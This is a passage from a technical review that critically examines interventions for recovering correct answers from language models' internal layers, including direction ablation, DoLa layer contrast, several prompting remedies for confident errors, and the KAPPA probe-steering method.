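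The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens is also uncertain, because it depends on four prompts where the correct name ranked 8th or 9th under the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st under the logit lens. With a rank cutoff of 25 instead of 10, both lenses would have found the correct name in 25 errors. Even with the original cutoff, a difference of four prompts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125).

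### Removing the false name

The intervention erases one direction from the model's vectors. Let v be the direction that the Jacobian lens associates with the false name, scaled to length 1. At each of layers 19 to 29, and at every position in the text, the procedure replaces the vector h with

h − (h · v) v

The product h · v measures how much of the vector h points along v, and the subtraction removes that part. Davide and Collovà then reran Minerva on the 25 errors where the Jacobian lens had revealed the correct answer, and repeated the test with other directions.

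| Direction removed | Answers that changed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| False name | 22 of 25 | 11 |
| Random direction | 7 of 25 | 0 |
| Unrelated token | 3 of 25 | 0 |
| True name | 12 of 25 | 0 |
| Direction used by the probe | 3 of 25 | 0 |

Two people judged the answers in the first two rows without knowing which intervention had produced them. When the intervention targeted the false name, they agreed 84% of the time on whether the answer was corrected. Removing the false name also partly corrected five answers, left six as wrong as before and made three worse. With so few prompts, the true correction rate could be from 27% to 63%.

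This is good evidence that many of the errors occur only if the false name remains in these layers. But the controls are weaker than they seem. A vector in Minerva has 4,096 numbers, so a random direction typically accounts for a tiny part of it, and removing that part changes little. Matching the random direction's length to that of the false name's direction makes no difference, because the formula scales every direction to length 1. Removing the true name is a stronger change, but it was very unlikely to make the model say the true name.

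The 11 corrections cover only eight facts, because four of them concern whether the liver or the kidneys filter blood. Counting each fact once, eight corrections against none would still be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.008). A bigger problem is that the liver does filter blood, so the planted falsehood isn't clearly false. On another prompt, about who composed Mozart's Ninth Symphony, the intervention changed the answer to Beethoven, but Mozart did write a symphony numbered nine. Without these two facts, six clear corrections remain.

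### Was the truth suppressed?

Davide and Collovà conclude that Minerva encoded the correct answer internally and overrode it. But the corrections could occur without any overriding, because removing the leading answer can expose the runner-up. For example, a toy model might have the vector (5, 3), where the first number is Saskatoon's score and the second is Regina's. Removing Saskatoon's direction leaves (0, 3), and the model answers Regina. Regina may have been second at every layer, without anything having lowered its score.

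The second-ranked answer is also likely to be right in this study, because Minerva has learned the facts and usually gives them when asked. It is much less likely to be right for the confident errors that Huang and colleagues collected, where the second-ranked token seldom began the correct answer. A useful control would have been to block the false name at the output without changing the layers. If this had corrected the same 11 answers, it would have shown that intervening on the layers was unnecessary.

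The intervention covers every position, so from layer 19 onwards it also weakens the word "London" in the user's question. The question that remains is close to "How many inhabitants does the capital of France have?", which naturally leads to Paris. Restricting the removal to the position where the answer begins would show whether the model had already selected the false name by then. This matters for the Saskatoon case, because a question about the capital of Saskatchewan contains no false name to remove.

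Davide and Collovà tried the intervention only on errors where the correct answer was readable with the Jacobian lens, and not on the other four, so they can't tell whether the lens predicts which errors the intervention can fix. The choice of lens made almost no difference to how often the intervention worked. Directions from the Jacobian lens restored the correct name in 13 cases and directions from the logit lens in 12, according to an automatic check.

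Finally, the intervention requires knowing which name is false. Removing whatever name the model gives would avoid this requirement, but it would also remove correct names. When Davide and Collovà removed the true name on 116 prompts that Minerva answered correctly, the name disappeared from 99 of the answers. In one case the model wrote that the Mona Lisa was the work of "an Italian artist named Italian painter". If applied to every answer, the procedure would remove about nine correct names for each error it fixed.

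### Why removing the probe's direction did nothing

The probe separated true from false premises with 77% accuracy at layer 10, but removing its direction restored none of the 25 answers. Davide and Collovà infer that the probe detects information the model doesn't use when it answers, which may be true, but this experiment is a poor test of it.

If the model uses the direction to detect false premises, removing it should make corrections less likely. A better test would be to strengthen the signal, as Chen and colleagues did with their steering vector. Davide and Collovà also removed the direction only at layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was about 61%. By those layers, the model may have already copied the information into other directions. The result shows that this particular removal doesn't help, but not whether the model uses the signal in earlier layers.

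### Contrasting late layers with early ones

Decoding by contrasting layers, or DoLa, is a well-known method that doesn't need to know which name is false. Chuang and colleagues published it in 2024. They assumed that later layers add factual knowledge, so that a correct answer gains probability late but may still not gain enough to win. DoLa therefore rewards tokens for how much they have gained. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, describe the procedure, which repeats the following steps for each new token:

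1. Compute the model's usual probabilities at the final layer.
2. Apply the logit lens to a set of earlier layers and choose the one whose probabilities differ most from the final ones.
3. Discard every token whose final probability is less than a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the top token's.
4. Score each remaining token as log p_final − log p_early, and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.

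After the softmax, each token's probability is proportional to p_final / p_early. The example below uses invented numbers in which the final layer gives Saskatoon twice the probability of Regina.

| Case | Token | p_early | p_final | Ratio | Probability under DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth rises late | Saskatoon | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 | 17% |
| | Regina | 0.02 | 0.30 | 15 | 83% |
| Truth peaks in the middle | Saskatoon | 0.05 | 0.60 | 12 | 95% |
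| | Regina | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 5% |

In the first case, DoLa corrects the answer to Regina. In the second, a middle layer favoured Regina and later layers pushed it down, so DoLa lowers Regina's score because of its early lead and makes the error worse. DoLa therefore works against the correct answer in the very pattern where a suppressed answer might be recovered. Recovering it would instead require adding the earlier layer's scores or stopping at that layer, as Halawi and colleagues did with prompts that contained false examples.

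The filter in step 3 also prevents DoLa from changing most confident errors. It keeps a token only if its probability is at least a tenth of the top token's. If the top token has probability p, the runner-up has at most 1 − p, which is less than 0.1p when p is above 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Saskatoon's first token was about 77 times as probable as the runner-up, so it would be the only token left and DoLa would select it. The standard method could still change a few confident errors, because an answer of several tokens can average 0.95 even if its first token is below 0.91.

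### DoLa on ten models

The original DoLa results covered only the first generation of Meta's Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models with roughly 7 to 72 billion parameters, as part of a larger study of methods that steer models without retraining them. They used TruthfulQA and FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers the true continuation of a news text to false ones. For each model, they reported the settings that worked best.

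On the version of TruthfulQA with one correct option, DoLa raised the accuracy of the first Llama 7B from 26% to 32% and that of Pythia-6.9B from 23% to 26%. It made no difference to five models and lowered the accuracy of three, most of all Qwen2-72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. On FACTOR, the first Llama 7B gained five points and no other model gained more than one. These results are poor, given that the researchers had tuned DoLa's settings in its favour.

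Part of the original success came from a scoring mistake. Chuang and colleagues treated the differences in step 4 as log-probabilities without applying the softmax, which can favour answers of a certain length. On another TruthfulQA measure, the first Llama appeared to improve from 0.41 to 0.64, but with correct scoring it reached 0.52, still a clear improvement.

Da Silva and colleagues also used the logit lens to look for the reason. On TruthfulQA, the tokens of true and false answers both had low probabilities in the early layers and then started rising at the same layer, so an early layer gives little indication of which answer is true. This is one of the few layer-by-layer measurements on popular myths, and it shows no stage at which the true answer stands out before the false one starts to rise. However, the curves combine many questions, so they could hide a minority in which the true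 answer does stand out first.

### Remedies tested on confident errors

*The Alignment Paradox* measures how well DoLa and four other remedies, none of which require retraining, reduce confident errors. Huang and colleagues required each remedy to preserve at least 97% of the confident correct answers. In their summary for LLaMA-3-8B, layer contrast (DoLa) reduced confident errors the most, from 324 to 297, or by 8.3%.

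The detailed results for four other models are less favourable. Each cell shows the share of confident errors that a remedy eliminated, followed by the share of confident correct answers that stayed correct.

| Remedy | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Tülu 3 (preference stage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% / 99.8% | 0.5% / 100% | 3.2% / 99.7% | 0.5% / 98.8% |
| Invite "I do not know" | 7.8% / 97.2% | 74.8% / 65.2% | 5.0% / 98.7% | 18.3% / 92.0% |
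| Ask the model to review its answer | 6.8% / 99.2% | 6.0% / 99.3% | 13.4% / 93.6% | 99.5% / 1.9% |
| Compare five samples | 6.3% / 99.0% | 1.5% / 100% | 5.2% / 99.5% | 4.6% / 98.6% |
| Layer contrast | 6.2% / 99.5% | 5.7% / 80.5% | 3.4% / 99.0% | 2.2% / 98.3% |
| Withhold high-entropy answers | 8.3% / 97.7% | 7.7% / 98.3% | 7.4% / 98.7% | 4.8% / 99.0% |

In the first row, up to 3.7% of the errors disappeared without any remedy, presumably because of small differences in how the researchers ran or scored the test. Layer contrast eliminated only 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points more than this baseline, and in the best of those results Qwen3-8B lost a fifth of its correct answers. The summary's figure of 8.3% is hard to reconcile with these numbers. For the "I do not know" prompt, the summary also reports 65.2% retention and a 5.6% reduction in errors for LLaMA-3-8B, while the detailed results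 report the same retention for Qwen3-8B with a 74.8% reduction.

Huang and colleagues counted an error as eliminated even if the model abstained or hedged instead of giving the correct answer. The prompt eliminated 74.8% of Qwen3-8B's errors, but abstentions and hedges made up 73.7 of those 74.8 percentage points, so it recovered almost no correct answers. Abstaining can still be useful, since a user is usually better off with no answer than with a wrong one. But the prompt also made the model withhold about a third of the answers it had right.

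The largest recovery came from asking LLaMA-3.1-8B to review its own answer, which corrected about 10% of its confident errors but also lost 6.4% of its correct answers. In the main results, this model gave 4,996 confident correct answers and only 596 confident errors, so at those rates the review would correct about 60 errors and lose about 320 correct answers. Tülu 3, given the same request, abandoned nearly every answer, right or wrong.

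The layer contrast in these tests differs from the original DoLa. Huang and colleagues took the scores from a layer two or four layers before the end and subtracted a fifth of them from the final scores. In a separate experiment, they tried 24 settings on 200 confident errors and 200 correct answers per model. The median rank of the gold answer didn't improve in any of the eight settings they report. With layer 20 of Mistral-7B, for example, it fell from 16th to 20th, and the contrast corrected 11% of the errors but made 8% of the correct answers wrong.

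They argue that this happens because the middle layers lack the fact, so subtracting their scores only adds noise. But if a middle layer favoured the correct answer and later layers suppressed it, subtracting that layer's scores would also lower the answer's ranking. Adding the middle layer's scores instead would help separate the two explanations, because the correct answer should rise only if the layer favours it over other plausible names.

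### Making the model follow a probe

Multiple-choice questions have the same few options each time, so a probe can learn to choose among them. DoLa lacks this way of recovering answers. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the vector at the end of the prompt. The knowledge probe predicts which option is correct, and the prediction probe predicts which option the model will choose. Their method, KAPPA, changes the vector so that the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's.

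Let the columns of W_k and W_p be the weights of the knowledge and prediction probes, with one column for each option. Leaving out the constants, KAPPA replaces the vector h with

h′ = h + W_p (W_pᵀ W_p)⁻¹ (W_kᵀ h − W_pᵀ h)

The last bracket is the difference between the two probes' scores, and the rest of the formula gives the smallest change to h that removes it. Suppose the prediction probe gives options A and B scores of 3 and 1, while the knowledge probe gives them 1 and 2. After the change, the prediction probe also gives scores of 1 and 2, so the model should favor B. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the change depends on the question.

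The table shows accuracy in per cent. For KAPPA, it gives the best of three versions, which intervene at one, three or six layers. BBQ-Age tests for age stereotypes, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, presented here as multiple-choice questions.

| Dataset and model | Model alone | DoLa | Fixed steering vector | KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 55.6 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
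| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 58.5 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| BBQ-Age, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6 | 33.2 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

These are the largest gains of any intervention described here. They count as recovery because KAPPA isn't given the correct option for a new question, and the accuracy figures already account for any correct answers it changes to wrong ones. KAPPA also raised the TruthfulQA accuracy of newer models, from 56.5% to 61.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 71.6% to 77.7% for Qwen3-14B. Park and colleagues don't report separate results for confident errors.

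Whether the gains are evidence of hidden knowledge depends on what the knowledge probe learned. It trained on correct answers from the same dataset, and true answers in TruthfulQA have recognisable wording. The decision tree that had no access to the questions did about as well on an older format of the test as these probes do here. On BBQ, the correct option is often that the answer is undetermined, and Park and colleagues found that the probe chose this option more often than the model did. In both cases, the probe could have learned to prefer a type of answer regardless of the question. Training a probe without the questions would show how much of its accuracy comes from such preferences.

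Ordinary knowledge questions also give little sign that models regularly hold correct facts that they fail to choose. If they did, one would expect a large gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's on these datasets. The two were within 0.6 points of each other on tests of science, social science and medicine, and the probe was 2.6 to 3.4 points higher on humanities questions. Using the probe's choice would also often be more accurate than using KAPPA's. With Qwen2.5 on TruthfulQA, it would give 80.1% accuracy instead of 64.1%.

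The probes carried over only partly to other datasets, mostly between tasks that need similar skills. Park and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA adjustment to Qwen2.5 while it generated free-form answers to the questions, and accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2%. On mathematics problems, the equivalent adjustment lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 90.7%.

The small gain on open answers is to be expected. A multiple-choice prompt contains the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it, and guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. The options also have the same labels in every question, so a probe can learn one direction for A and another for B from thousands of different questions. Open questions have no such labels. The correct answer may be "Regina" for one and "Belgium" for another, and a score for option B can't be used to make the model produce either.

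One could turn an open question into a multiple-choice one by first collecting several candidate answers, but the correct answer would have to be among them. When Huang and colleagues resampled answers to questions that had produced confident errors, the correct answer rarely appeared.
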